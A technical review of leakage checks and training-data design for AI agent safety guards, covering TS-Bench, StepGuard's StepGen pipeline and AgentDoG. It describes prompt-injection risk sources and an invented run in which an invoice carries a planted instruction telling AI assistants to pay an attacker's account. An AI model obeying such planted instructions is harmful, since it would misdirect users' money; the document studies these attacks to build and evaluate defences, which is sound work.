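- The shares below 0.90 and below 0.80 are the percentages of test items whose qᵢ is under each line.

Suppose a test has four items with nearest-neighbour similarities of 0.62, 0.71, 0.78 and 0.93. The maximum is 0.93 and the MMS is 3.04/4 = 0.76. Three of the four items (75%) are below 0.90, and the same three are below 0.80. With only four items, the 99th percentile is practically the same as the maximum. A reader who saw only the MMS would think the test was far from the training data. But the item at 0.93 may be a paraphrase of something the guard trained on, so somebody should read the pair.

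### TS-Bench

Mou and colleagues released TS-Bench in January 2026 with a training part and a test part, and trained their guard, TS-Guard, on the training part. They separated the two parts in two ways.

The training and test parts are separated mostly by source. AgentDojo and AgentHarm appear only in the test part. AgentAlign, a dataset for training agents to refuse harmful tasks, appears only in the training part, where it supplies 673 steps.

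Mou and colleagues used Agent Security Bench (ASB) in both the training and test parts, splitting it by domain. Academic search, autonomous driving and system administration added another 1,520 steps to the training part, and the other seven domains, including finance, law and medicine, supplied 5,237 test steps. Each domain has its own agent and its own set of 40 attack tools, but one group of researchers designed all ten domains to the same plan.

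Mou and colleagues treat a similarity below 0.90 as a sign that nothing leaked. They consider this threshold strict because earlier work usually counted only a similarity of 1.0 as leakage. The table gives their main results.

| Training data | Test data | MMS, instruction | MMS, tools | MMS, both | Maximum, instruction | Instructions below 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASB, 3 domains | ASB, 7 domains | 0.807 | 0.759 | 0.777 | 0.906 | 41.0% |
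| ASB, 3 domains | AgentDojo | 0.728 | 0.600 | 0.659 | 0.816 | 95.3% |
| ASB, 3 domains | AgentHarm | unreliable | 0.579 | 0.639 | unreliable | unreliable |
| AgentAlign | ASB, 7 domains | 0.769 | 0.566 | 0.636 | 0.848 | 83.8% |
| AgentAlign | AgentDojo | 0.776 | 0.793 | 0.751 | 0.920 | 67.5% |
| AgentAlign | AgentHarm | 0.787 | 0.819 | 0.783 | 0.898 | 62.8% |

The figures in the unreliable row are inconsistent, because the 99th percentile (0.846) is higher than the maximum (0.714). The MMS is also 0.714, so somebody may have copied the mean into the maximum column, but no conclusion should depend on this row.

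Mou and colleagues found a small overlap by their own rule. When they compared instructions, 18 of the 1,220 AgentDojo steps (1.48%) had a similarity of 0.90 or above, and the closest ASB test step was at 0.906. They describe the overlap as negligible. That seems fair for a few steps just over the threshold, though seeing the matching pairs would have been more convincing than the percentage.

The choice of similarity threshold matters more than these few exceptions. *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (2026), which is not about safety, describes the same kind of check with a stricter threshold. It compares 110 test questions with 174 training questions and 2,564 pieces of subtitle text, counts anything at 0.8 or above as a near-duplicate, and finds none. At that threshold, 59% of the ASB test steps in TS-Bench would have a near-duplicate in the training part.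 Similarity values depend on the embedding model and the type of text, so 0.8 is no more correct than 0.90. One way to justify a threshold is to have a language model judge sample pairs at different similarities.

TS-Guard's scores give this view some support. It improved on the F1 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the general model it started from, by 31.8 points on ASB-Traj, where it had trained on neighbouring domains, and by 35.7 points on AgentDojo-Traj, which contributed nothing to its training. A guard that had learned only the surface features of its training sources should have gained much less on AgentDojo-Traj.

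However, a comparison with other models suggests that TS-Guard benefited from training on data from the same source as one of its benchmarks. It led the next best model by 31.7 points on ASB-Traj, the only benchmark that also supplied training data, compared with 13.9 on AgentDojo-Traj and 3.8 on AgentHarm-Traj. The other models may be bad at recognising ASB's harmful tools, which few of them had trained on. That would still be a benefit of the shared source, and a similarity below 0.90 does not rule it out.

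### StepGuard

Zheng and colleagues applied the check in August 2026 to data they generated themselves. Their program, StepGen, uses language models to write agent runs. They drew 3,000 examples from its output for a first stage of training, in which the guard imitated correct answers, and 4,000 for a second stage, which used reinforcement learning. They then compared each set with five test sets.

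| Test set | MMS, instruction | MMS, tools | MMS, both | Tool descriptions below 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.85 / 0.85 | 80.1% / 81.8% |
| TS-Bench-Harm | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.87 / 0.86 | 0.83 / 0.83 | 90.6% / 94.7% |
| R-Judge | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.86 / 0.86 | 0.77 / 0.78 | 74.9% / 71.3% |
| TS-Bench-Dojo | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.87 / 0.86 | 0.83 / 0.84 | 84.7% / 99.7% |
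| ASSEBench, security part | 0.64 / 0.65 | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.74 / 0.74 | 100% / 100% |
| Within the training set | 0.78 / 0.83 | 0.90 / 0.93 | 0.88 / 0.91 | not reported |

In each cell, the first figure is for the 3,000 examples and the second for the 4,000.

The instructions appear to overlap little with the training data. Their MMS lies between 0.64 and 0.74, and the 99th percentile is never above 0.885. Only ATBench has any items that reach 0.90, at three runs in a thousand against each training set. It is therefore unlikely that the guard was trained on the same requests.

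ATBench is the closest test set because StepGen follows it when sampling tools and types of risk, so the two sources are not fully separate. StepGen reused the plan behind ATBench's runs, although no runs were copied between the two as far as the check can detect. "Separate sources" can therefore mean anything from two unrelated teams to two programs filling in the same scheme, and an evaluator should state which applies.

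Tool descriptions are much closer, with an MMS of about 0.87 on every test set except the security part of ASSEBench. Of the 564 R-Judge runs, 414 come with tool descriptions, and nearly 29% of those have descriptions that score 0.90 or above against the larger training set. Zheng and colleagues attribute this closeness to shared function, since two teams that independently describe a tool for sending mail will write much the same thing. They also say that similarity alone cannot show whether this helped the guard, so they retrained it without the overlapping tools.

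Shared tools can still make a benchmark easier, though. In AgentDojo-Traj, Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that 40 of the 51 tools had only safe calls or only unsafe ones. A guard that had learned from similar tools in its training data which ones tend to be safe or unsafe could classify many items without reading the rest. StepGen makes this harder by generating safe runs as well as unsafe ones with the same tools, so that the guard sees each tool in both.

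StepGuard's gains were not consistently largest on the test sets closest to its training data, although we would expect that pattern if closeness explained its scores. StepGuard improved on the accuracy of its starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, by 19.2 points on R-Judge, 14.2 on ATBench, 9.1 on TS-Bench-Dojo, 4.0 on the security part of ASSEBench and 1.7 on TS-Bench-Harm, which is the second closest by instruction. There is no sign of a strong link between closeness and gains, but five test sets are too few to settle the question, and the starting model already scored 84.6% or more on two of them, which left little room for improvement.

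Other teams make the same argument by checking for shared word sequences. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) compares the training data for Tri-Guard, an agent guard, with tasks and tool descriptions from ASB and AgentHarm. It reports no shared sequence of 10 or 13 words and claims only that there is no evidence of verbatim leakage. *SafeMCP* (2026), about another agent defence, makes the stronger claim that negligible overlap in sequences of 7 and 13 words confirms there was no contamination of its separately generated training data. The rewording experiments by Yang and colleagues show that word matching cannot rule out contamination. SafeMCP's training and test data also share an operating environment.

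### Where the inference is weak

#### Most of each run is missing from the comparison

The similarity checks in TS-Bench and StepGuard compare instructions and tool descriptions, but not the agent's actions, the tool results or the history of the run. In AgentDojo the attack arrives in a tool result, so such a check does not cover the text that makes the item dangerous.

In the mail run, a stranger's message orders the agent to forward the Contracts folder. The guard could have trained on a run in which a user asks for help with a travel booking and a web page contains the same order, word for word. The check would report no problem, because the two users' instructions are very different and so are most of the tools.

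The similarity check can just as easily err in the other direction, by giving a high score to runs that reveal little about each other's labels. StepGen produces safe and unsafe versions of a run that are identical up to the risky step. Because they share the same instruction and tools, their similarity is 1.0, but they have opposite labels. Training on one version would help the guard little in judging the other, and could even mislead it if it relied on the request. A clean check therefore supports the claim that the guard was not trained on the test's requests, which is much narrower than the claim that it was not trained on the test's attacks.

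#### The baseline is too easy to beat

Both teams argue that the similarity between their test and training data is low by comparing it with the similarity within the training set. They find that test items are farther from the training examples than the training examples are from one another. Almost any separate test would pass this check, because the examples in a synthetic training set resemble one another for reasons unrelated to the test.

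In the TS-Bench training data, the MMS for instructions is 0.995. Mou and colleagues do not say whether they excluded each example's match with itself, which always has a similarity of exactly 1. They must have excluded some of these matches, since one of the within-training averages is only 0.931. But even excluding all of them would leave the baseline very high, because each example is a single step, and several steps come from the same run and share one request. A step's nearest neighbour is therefore usually the next step of the same run.

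One of these baseline rows is also impossible as printed. The row for AgentAlign's tool descriptions lists an MMS of 0.999, with 4.15% of the examples below 0.90 and 2.37% below 0.80. Even if all the other examples scored 1, the mean would be below 0.994.

Zheng and colleagues do exclude each example's match with itself, and their baseline is lower, at 0.78 for instructions in the smaller set. But they don't exclude other versions of the same run. Suppose one training example in seven had another version with a similarity of 1, and the rest were as similar to their neighbours as ATBench is to the training set (0.74). The average would be 1/7 + (6/7 × 0.74) ≈ 0.78, which matches the reported baseline. Other versions of the same run could therefore explain the whole gap between ATBench and the baseline. A fairer comparison would exclude everything generated from the same scenario, or use the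 similarity between two datasets known to be unrelated.

The size of the training set also affects the result. Adding a training example can raise a test item's nearest-neighbour similarity but cannot lower it, so an MMS measured against 673 examples is not directly comparable with one measured against 4,000. For the same reason, separate results for each part of the training data can understate the overlap with the whole. TS-Guard was trained on ASB and AgentAlign together, but Mou and colleagues report the two separately. Its instruction MMS for AgentDojo against the combined set must be at least 0.776, the higher of the two values, and would be higher if some steps were closer to ASB and others to AgentAlign.

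#### Averages hide rare copies

In a test of 1,000 items, each with a nearest-neighbour similarity of 0.70, replacing one item with an exact copy of a training example raises the MMS from 0.7000 to 0.7003. Nine copies would raise it only to 0.7027, and the 99th percentile would stay at 0.70 because nine items are less than 1% of the test. ASB-Traj has 5,237 steps, so as many as 52 copies could be above its 99th percentile.

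The maximum similarity would show that there was a copy, but not how many there were. Readers can work out that number from the share of scores below 0.90 if the evaluator prints enough digits. The evaluator could more usefully give the count and list the closest pairs for readers to judge.

A few copies would hardly change an average score, but if they are concentrated in one type of risk, they could make up most of the evidence that the guard can handle that risk.

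#### Steps are not independent items

When a test consists of steps, these percentages exaggerate how many different things the evaluator has checked. The 1,220 steps of AgentDojo-Traj come from 97 user tasks, so each instruction occurs about 13 times on average. In StepGuard's comparison of these steps with the smaller training set, the maximum and the 99th percentile are both 0.8114, so at least a dozen steps have almost exactly the same similarity. The simplest explanation is that they share one request. The 18 AgentDojo steps above TS-Bench's cutoff may also come from a single task.

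A guard's score can also depend on whether steps or whole interactions are counted. AgentHarm-Traj has 72 harmful interactions, averaging 7.29 steps each, and 125 benign ones, averaging 1.65. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger weighted every interaction equally, whatever its length, TS-Guard's F1 fell from 0.902 to 0.719. The average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe cases rose slightly, from 0.754 to 0.776, so the guard was no worse at telling the two apart. F1 fell mostly because it depends on the share of unsafe cases, and 72% of the steps are harmful but only 37% of the interactions are. An overlap report should likewise give the number of distinct requests that have a close match, as well as the number of steps that do.

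#### The search runs in one direction

The MMS uses only the similarity between each test item and its closest training example, so it doesn't measure how many other training examples are also close. If a test item's closest match in a training set of 3,000 has a similarity of 0.85, the item contributes 0.85 to the MMS whether the other training examples are about unrelated matters or are all variations on the same theme. In the second case, the developers have in effect trained the guard for this item.

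Zheng and colleagues conclude from their table that the training data do not concentrate near any of the test sets. The table cannot show this. To test it, they could turn the search around and compute, for each training example, the similarity to the nearest test item:

reverse MMS = (1/m) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(tᵢ, sⱼ).

A high value would mean that much of the training set lies close to the test. They could also count the training examples within a chosen similarity of each test item, which is easier to interpret. Both calculations reuse the similarities from the original check, so they would take almost no extra work.

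### Comparing whole distributions

Nearest-neighbour statistics compare one pair at a time. Other statistical methods test whether two whole sets could come from the same distribution, but the leakage checks for TS-Bench and StepGuard include none of them.

The easiest to understand uses a classifier. The evaluator mixes training and test examples, labels each with the set it came from, and trains a classifier h on part of the mixture to recover these labels. On the remaining part, the evaluator computes

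AUC = Pr( h(x_test) > h(x_train) ),

the probability that a randomly chosen test example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen training example. A value of 0.5 means that the classifier can do no better than guess, and 1 means that it can separate the sets perfectly. *State Machine Guided Multi-Relational Synthetic Data from Logs for Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses this test to find out whether synthetic log records look like real ones, in which case a value near 0.5 is good. With agent data, all steps of one run must go into the same part of the mixture, or the classifier can recognise the run instead of the dataset.

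The same test could quantify claims about safety data. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained chat models to refuse harmful requests and evaluated them on three safety benchmarks that they call out-of-distribution. The training prompts and the benchmarks share a broad subject, so the label alone does not show how different they are. An AUC would give some indication. *Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference* (2026), a paper on privacy, uses a rule of thumb that counts AUCs up to 0.6 as negligible shift and AUCs above 0.8 as severe.

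A high AUC is not evidence that nothing leaked. Suppose that 1% of a test consists of exact copies from the training set and the classifier separates everything else perfectly. It can do no better than chance on the copies, so the AUC is 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995. Conversely, two fresh samples from the same generator would give an AUC of about 0.5 even if they had no examples in common. An evaluator therefore needs the classifier to measure distribution shift and the nearest-neighbour search to measure copying.

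The classifier may also separate the sets by something trivial, such as the format of a date. Its output for individual examples helps to find this out. As *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) explains, the odds that the classifier assigns are proportional to the likelihood ratio of the two distributions. If c(x) is the estimated probability that x comes from the test, and the classifier learned from n test and m training examples, then

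p_test(x) / p_train(x) = (m/n) · c(x) / (1 − c(x)).

If both sets contribute equal numbers of runs, a run with c(x) = 0.9 is nine times as likely to appear in the test as in the training data. An evaluator could sort the test runs by this ratio and read the highest-ranked ones to see what is new about the test.

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, needs no classifier. It starts from a kernel k, a function that gives a high value to two similar examples and a low value to two different ones. Let X and X′ be independent draws from the training distribution, and Y and Y′ independent draws from the test distribution. In the form given in *A Kernel Approach to Multivariate Generalized Gammas Convolutions* (2026), which credits Gretton and colleagues (2012) with the measure,

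MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2 E[k(X, Y)].

The first two terms are the average similarity within each set, and the last is twice the average similarity between them. Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 between training examples, 0.50 between test examples, and 0.40 between a training example and a test example. Then MMD² = 0.60 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.40 = 0.30. If the average between the sets were 0.55, MMD² would be zero.

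Since the last term covers every pair, the MMD reflects how much of the training data lies near the test set, which the MMS does not. It also includes the comparison with each set's similarity to itself. The usual sample estimate, given in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026), leaves out the pairs that match an example with itself, so it avoids the doubt about TS-Bench's baseline. But the MMD, like the MMS, is made of averages, so it would not detect a single copy among a thousand items.

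The MMD can miss differences between the sets if the kernel is poorly chosen. With cosine similarity, it compares only the average direction of the embeddings in each set, and two very different sets can have the same average. With a characteristic kernel, such as the Gaussian exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

No single MMD value counts as large in every comparison. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) notes that the threshold typically depends on the sample sizes. The evaluator can set one by shuffling the examples between the two sets many times, recomputing the MMD after each shuffle, and checking whether the original MMD is larger than nearly all the shuffled values. With thousands of examples, even an unimportant difference will be statistically significant, so the size of the MMD matters as well.

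Any similarity measure can only compare what goes into the embeddings. *SynAE* (2026), a framework for comparing synthetic agent runs with real ones, breaks each run into its instructions and responses, its tool calls and its final output. The same breakdown would let a guard's developers compare actions as well as requests, though *SynAE*'s data are not about safety.

Even then, some shifts go undetected. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), which studied decision models in general, reports that every embedding-based detector it tested missed a change in class proportions. A simple chi-square test on the model's predicted labels detected the change in 95 to 99% of cases. A change in proportions normally also changes the mix of inputs, which a good detector should notice. But if the safe and unsafe examples have nearly the same embeddings, the mix looks the same at any proportion. This is true of StepGen's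 paired runs when only the instruction and tools are embedded.

A change in the labelling rule is even harder to detect. *Available Guardrails* (2026) makes the general point that when only the outcomes change and the distribution of inputs stays the same, comparing inputs provides no information that could correct for the change. If two datasets label the same run by different rules, the two copies still have a similarity of 1.0 and an MMD of zero. Finding the difference requires comparing the labels or the annotators' instructions.

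## The view that the training pool should be broader than any benchmark

A similarity check compares a training set with a test once both exist. Developers can also act earlier and design the training pool to cover more than any one benchmark does. Zheng and colleagues offer this as a further reason to trust StepGuard's scores, alongside their similarity figures. They claim that their pool is broader in three ways:

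- It covers all eight risk sources that occur across the six benchmarks they consider, while each single benchmark covers only some of them.
- It mixes single proposed actions with runs of several steps, in proportions that match no benchmark.
- It includes runs in which an agent uses a powerful tool legitimately.

On this view, a guard trained on narrow data can learn shortcuts that only work on similar benchmarks. In AgentDojo, for example, the attack is always in a tool result, so a guard trained on such runs could learn to ignore the user's request. If the training pool also contains harmful requests, malicious tools and runs in which nothing is wrong, that shortcut causes errors during training. A guard that still scores well is then more likely to have learned a rule that works elsewhere.

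The argument for breadth is about what the guard learns and has little bearing on leaks. Breadth can't replace a similarity check, because a broad pool can still contain a whole benchmark. If a developer merged six benchmarks into a training set, the set would be broader than any of them, but every test item would have leaked.

### How StepGen builds a group of runs

StepGen relies on one language model, GLM-5.1, for nearly all of its work. It produces runs in groups of four:

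1. It samples a risk source, a failure mode (how the agent goes wrong, such as giving a tool the wrong parameters) and a harm (such as financial loss). A compatibility table rules out combinations that make no sense.
2. It draws between 8 and 15 tools from a library of about 9,200. Of these, 9,136 come from public servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to agents, and 112 are desktop tools such as mail and calendars.
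3. The model drafts a scenario in which the danger arises naturally, then turns the draft into a structured plan. The plan gives each step's tool and parameters, and records whether each parameter comes from the user, an earlier tool result or the system. Exactly one step must be the first unsafe action, the "anchor". StepGen tries again if a plan has no anchor or several, and gives up after three failures in a row.
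4. The model writes the unsafe run step by step, playing both the agent and most of the tools. If the danger is supposed to come from a tool, StepGen plants it where the agent will read it before the anchor.
5. StepGen keeps everything before the anchor and writes two new endings. In the "Refuse" ending, the agent declines the risky action. In the "Aware" ending, it points out the risk and continues the task safely.
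6. It writes a separate benign run in which the same set of tools serves an ordinary request.
7. It labels every action safe or unsafe, adds an explanation, and filters the groups.

In symbols, the two safe endings in step 5 are

τᵐ = τᵁ₍<i\*₎ ∘ ReRoll(P₍≥i\*₎, m), with m = Refuse or Aware,

where τᵁ is the unsafe run, i\* the position of the anchor, P the plan, and ∘ joins the old beginning to the new ending.

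The filter has two stages. Fixed rules first check that the tool calls are valid, that parameters come from the sources specified in the plan, and that planted text is in a tool result and not in the user's request. GLM-5.1 then scores the group from 0 to 3 on each of six criteria, such as whether the anchor is really the unsafe step and whether the tool results are plausible. To pass, a group needs at least 14 of the 18 points and no zeros. StepGen regenerates near misses once. In the batch for indirect prompt injection, 5,048 of 5,250 groups passed the rules, but only 1,630 (31.0%) passed both stages.

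In an invented group of runs for a payment tool, a user asks the agent to pay a printing firm's $480 invoice. The agent looks up the firm's saved account, which ends in 21, and opens the invoice. The invoice contains a planted instruction for AI assistants to pay an account ending in 77 instead. The first three runs are identical up to this point.

| Run | What the agent does | Label |
|---|---|---|
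| Unsafe | It pays $480 to the account ending in 77. | unsafe |
| Refuse | It declines to pay, explains why in a sentence, and stops. | safe |
| Aware | It warns the user about the planted line and pays $480 to the account ending in 21. | safe |
| Benign | In a separate run, a user asks it to pay $900 in rent to a new account ending in 58 and supplies the number. It pays. | safe |

No single obvious cue separates the unsafe run from the others. A guard that flags every payment gets the Aware and benign runs wrong, one that flags every run with planted text gets Refuse and Aware wrong, and one that flags every payment to a new account gets the benign run wrong. The guard has to trace where the account number came from, or at least combine several cues. For 15 especially sensitive tools, including PayPal, Stripe and a command line, StepGen also pairs each unsafe call with an authorised call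 to the same tool, using parameters from the user.

The method also has weaknesses. GLM-5.1 has the full plan when it writes the agent's actions, including the step that is supposed to go wrong. Unsafe runs therefore contain the model's imitation of a fooled agent, and real mistakes may look different. Refuse runs usually end right after the refusal, so a guard that judges whole runs could learn to recognise them by their endings.

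Another problem is that the same model plans, writes, labels and audits the runs, so an error it makes consistently could pass every stage. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the data may inherit the model's gaps and biases. The 100 runs they checked by hand came from another dataset, so that check did not cover StepGen's labels.

AuraGen, the engine in *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data*, works in the opposite order, starting with benign runs and then injecting labelled risks of a chosen difficulty. Zheng and colleagues object that AuraGen labels whole plans rather than individual steps, so a guard trained on its data has less chance to learn where a run goes wrong.

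### Breadth through scale in AgentDoG

StepGen borrows its classification of risks from *AgentDoG*, which came out earlier in 2026. The classification has 8 risk sources, 14 failure modes and 10 harms, which makes 1,120 possible combinations. For each run, the pipeline samples one risk source, one failure mode and one harm, picks some tools, and decides in advance whether the run will be safe or unsafe. A planner then writes the task and marks the point where the risk enters. A run counts as unsafe only if the agent goes wrong after that point, so an attack alone is not enough. About 52% of the runs passed the quality checks.

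The dataset is much larger than StepGen's, with more than 100,000 runs, or about 90 for each combination if spread evenly. Its library has about 10,000 tools, compared with 114 in R-Judge. But *AgentDoG* describes a pipeline in which every run includes a risk. In the safe runs, the agent notices the risk and deals with it. The pipeline has no counterpart to StepGen's benign run, which contains no risk.

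This breadth did not prevent over-defence. The follow-up, *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), reports that the earlier guard caught 88.9% of the unsafe runs in ATBench with a precision of 59.2%. ATBench has 497 unsafe and 503 safe runs, so the guard raised false alarms on about 305 safe runs, or 61% of them.

An unfamiliar format can hardly explain this, because ATBench came from the same kind of pipeline, although it uses a separate library of 2,292 tools, none of which occur in AgentDoG's training data. The missing benign runs may explain part of it, but they can't explain all of it, because many of ATBench's safe runs show the agent handling a risk correctly, and AgentDoG had trained on plenty of runs like that.

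### Choosing a thousand examples by influence

AgentDoG 1.5 first broadens the training pool and then discards most of it. The pool covers 5,973 tools and tool servers, 15 risk sources, 21 failure modes and 11 harms. AgentDoG 1.5 thins out the common categories, keeps rare ones if their labels are well supported, and then selects roughly 1,000 examples for training. The risk sources, failure modes and harms allow 3,465 combinations, so the selected examples can include fewer than a third of them.

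Their reason is that many examples in a large pool are redundant or teach superficial patterns. To find the useful ones, they use an influence function, which estimates, without retraining the model, how training on one example would change its behaviour on another.

The estimate uses gradients. Let g_z be the gradient of the model's loss on a training example z, which is the direction in parameter space that increases the loss fastest. A small training step on z moves the parameters from θ to θ − ηg_z, where η is the step size. If g_t is the gradient of the loss on some target example t, the step changes the loss on t by approximately

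−η (g_z · g_t).

A positive dot product means that training on z also improves the model on t. Suppose a model has two parameters and the gradient for t is (2, 1). A training example with gradient (3, 1) has a dot product of 7 and should help. One with gradient (1, −2) has a dot product of 0 and should make no difference, and one with gradient (−2, 0) has a dot product of −4 and should make the model worse on t.

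The selection method in *AgentDoG 1.5* comes from Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, who define the score as

s(z) = g_zᵀ H⁻¹ g_target.

H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the training loss curves around the current parameters. Its inverse, H⁻¹, adjusts for training moving the parameters more easily in some directions than in others. The formula in *AgentDoG 1.5* omits H⁻¹, which leaves the plain dot product from the example above.

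The target is a set Q of prompts, each with a correct answer that identifies the risk and a wrong answer that misses it. For prompt q, let g_q⁺ and g_q⁻ be the gradients of the loss on the correct and the wrong answer, averaged over their tokens. Then

g_target = (1/|Q|) Σ π_q (g_q⁺ − g_q⁻), with π_q = p_q⁺ / (p_q⁺ + p_q⁻),

where p_q⁺ and p_q⁻ are the probabilities that the model gives the two answers, adjusted for their length. An example gets a high score if training on it would make the correct answers more likely relative to the wrong ones.

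The weight π_q gives more influence to prompts that the model already tends to answer correctly, so a prompt with π_q = 0.9 counts four and a half times as much as one with π_q = 0.2. Lin and colleagues argue that a model is easiest to move towards behaviour it is already close to. They also prove that, to a first approximation, their weights improve the model at least as much as equal weights would. But they measure improvement by the average of −log(1 − π_q), whose gradient produces the weights π_q. Using log π_q instead would have produced the weights 1 − π_q, and the prompts that the model tends to get wrong would have counted most.

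This choice matters for a guard. If the model is worst at recognising malicious tools, the prompts about malicious tools have the least influence on which examples are kept. A pool that covers 15 risk sources could then become a training set that mostly trains the model on the sources it already handles.

Lin and colleagues also tested their method on general tasks, using it to select 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples to train Llama-2-7B, an open language model. Compared with a random 5%, their selection raised F1 on a multilingual question-answering test by 7.3 points but lowered the MMLU score by 0.3 points.

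#### Which prompts the scores are computed against

To trust a guard trained this way, one needs to know where Q came from. If its prompts were test items from a benchmark, the developers would have used the test's correct answers to choose the training data. That would be a leak even if no test item entered the training set. It would also count as direct contamination under the criterion Angulo and colleagues propose, because keeping the benchmark private would have prevented it. A similarity check could easily miss the leak, since a training example can be useful for a test item without being worded like it.

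*AgentDoG 1.5* describes Q only as "a small set of safety target prompts" and does not give their origin in its account of the selection. A leak is therefore possible but not established. The prompts may well have come from the training pool, which would be harmless.

The guard's scores don't show whether the target prompts came from ATBench. Comparing the 4-billion-parameter versions, the newer guard's accuracy was 72.4% on ATBench, up from 64.0% for the older one, but its accuracy on R-Judge was almost the same, at 92.2% compared with 91.8%. Target prompts taken from ATBench could produce this pattern. But there was also less room for improvement on R-Judge, and the newer guard started from a newer model and learned from explanations written by GPT-5.4. Publishing Q would be the simplest way to resolve the question. The developers could also repeat the selection with prompts from an unrelated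 source and see whether the gain on ATBench remains.

AgentDoG 1.5, trained on a thousand chosen examples, was a more balanced guard than the original AgentDoG. It wrongly flagged about 35% of ATBench's safe runs, compared with 61% for the original, but it also caught fewer of the unsafe ones (80.3% instead of 88.9%). So much else changed between the versions that nobody can say how much of the difference is due to the selection. Still, the result suggests that the number of runs in a pool is a poor measure of its value.

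### What StepGen's ingredients add

Zheng and colleagues tested two components of StepGen by leaving each out and retraining the guard on the same number of examples, using only the first stage of training.

Adding benign runs that reuse the same tools raised F1 on TS-Bench-Harm from 69.2 to 75.2. Supporters of a broader pool would expect such a gain, because the guard can no longer treat a sensitive tool as a sign of danger. A range of scores from repeated training runs would make the result more convincing. Another guard that Zheng and colleagues trained on all 3,000 first-stage examples scored 78.2 on the same test, three points above the better guard in this comparison. If guards trained on similar data can differ by three points, a six-point difference is suggestive but not overwhelming. They also report this ablation on only one test, which has 416 items.

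The training data also includes labels for partial runs, so the guard learns to judge the latest step of an unfinished run as well as whole finished runs. With these labels, average accuracy on ATBench, R-Judge and the security part of ASSEBench rose from 80.4% to 83.8%, and average F1 rose from 82.0 to 83.4.

Accuracy rose by more than F1, which suggests that the guard mainly became less prone to false alarms. If we treat the three benchmarks as one test split evenly between safe and unsafe runs, we can roughly estimate that the guard's false-alarm rate halved, from about 28% to 14% of safe runs, while its catch rate fell from about 89% to 81%. That is a good trade for many uses, but an operator who cares most about missed attacks might prefer the guard without these labels.

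### How broad the pool is in practice

The retained pool has 10,815 records. Zheng and colleagues count them by risk source:

| Risk source | Share of the pool | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | 62.9% | 6,804 |
| A tool that does harm when it runs | 9.5% | 1,025 |
| Wrong or misleading information | 6.5% | 706 |
| Injection in a tool's description | 6.3% | 680 |
| Injection in the user's own prompt | 5.8% | 623 |
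| Injection in a code repository | 4.2% | 459 |
| Tampered tool results | 2.6% | 279 |
| Harmful request or jailbreak | 2.2% | 239 |

These add up to the whole pool, so the benign runs must be counted under the risk source of their group.

StepGen's pool has eight categories of risk source, but one dominates. Ecologists measure this kind of variety by the effective number of categories, 1 / Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of category k. Eight equally common categories would give 8, while StepGen's pool gives about 2.4, so by this measure it is only slightly more varied than a pool split evenly between two risk sources. Its failure modes are much better balanced, as each of the ten most common makes up between 7.8% and 9.3%.

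The table also lacks a row for the agent's own errors, which are one of ATBench's eight risk sources and the whole subject of HINTBench. Zheng and colleagues say that their final training set includes such failures, but none appear in the pool they drew it from. The pool's eighth category, injection in a code repository, is not among ATBench's original eight. ATBench's developers also deliberately balanced it across risk sources, at least in its first release. The pool covers a broader range of risk sources than AgentDojo or AgentHarm, but it is hard to see how its range is broader than ATBench's.

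Zheng and colleagues trained the guard on a balanced sample of 7,000 examples from the pool, half of them safe and half unsafe. Half are single steps and half are whole runs. The pool has only 2,908 unsafe records, so the 3,500 unsafe examples can't all come from different records. Presumably some runs appear twice, once as a whole and once as a single step. The sample therefore contains fewer separate scenarios than its size suggests.

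Sampling can't add variety to a rare category either. Even if every harmful-request record appeared twice, these would make up only 6.8% of the 7,000 examples. If about 27% of the distinct records are unsafe, as in the pool overall, the guard learned to recognise harmful requests from around 64 unsafe runs. According to StepGuard's page on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, all 7,000 examples are public, so other researchers can count the exact mix. They can't yet generate a larger pool with the same engine, StepGen, because it is due for a later release.

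#### A thousand more harmful requests

StepGuard performs poorly in areas where its training pool has little data. On TS-Bench-Harm, which tests harmful requests, it has an F1 of 75.2, while the content-moderation guards Llama Guard 3 and ProGuard reach 82.3 and 82.4. Failing to recognize malicious intent is also the most common way StepGuard misses danger, accounting for 53 of the 268 cases that Zheng and colleagues reviewed.

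They suspected that the guard had seen too few openly harmful requests, so they added 1,000 examples from ProGuard's data to the second stage of training. This is more than four times as many as the whole pool contains. F1 on TS-Bench-Harm rose by 7.8 points, to about 83, while F1 on TS-Bench-Dojo fell by only 0.2 points. They used this version of the guard only for the experiment.

There was no comparison with 1,000 extra examples of some other kind, so the larger amount of data may have helped. But more data should also have helped on TS-Bench-Dojo, and it didn't. Overlap is another possible explanation, because the published similarity check covers only the original 7,000 examples. Still, the most plausible explanation is that StepGuard's original training data had too few harmful requests. Harmful requests were already one of the eight risk sources, so a list of covered categories would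 not have revealed the shortage.

A guard trained on only two of ATBench's risk sources also did fairly well on the other six, so leaving a category out of training may matter less than thinly covered categories suggest. A developer who wants to claim breadth should therefore report the number of separate scenarios and the guard's catch rate and false-alarm rate for each category.

The claim about length should also say how many long runs the pool contains, because a pool can differ from every benchmark in its mix of lengths and still have none. If all its runs had between one and eight steps, for instance, their distribution might match no benchmark, but they would do little to prepare a guard for HINTBench, whose runs average 24 steps. The pool needs enough runs as long as those the guard will meet.

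The best evidence for broadening the benign content is StepGuard's remaining errors. Its training included legitimate uses of sensitive tools, yet these are still the most common cause of its false alarms. One reason may be that StepGen guarantees a matched authorised call for only 15 of the 5,078 tools in the pool. For the others, the benign run is an ordinary task with the same set of tools, and it need not include the call that was dangerous in the unsafe run.

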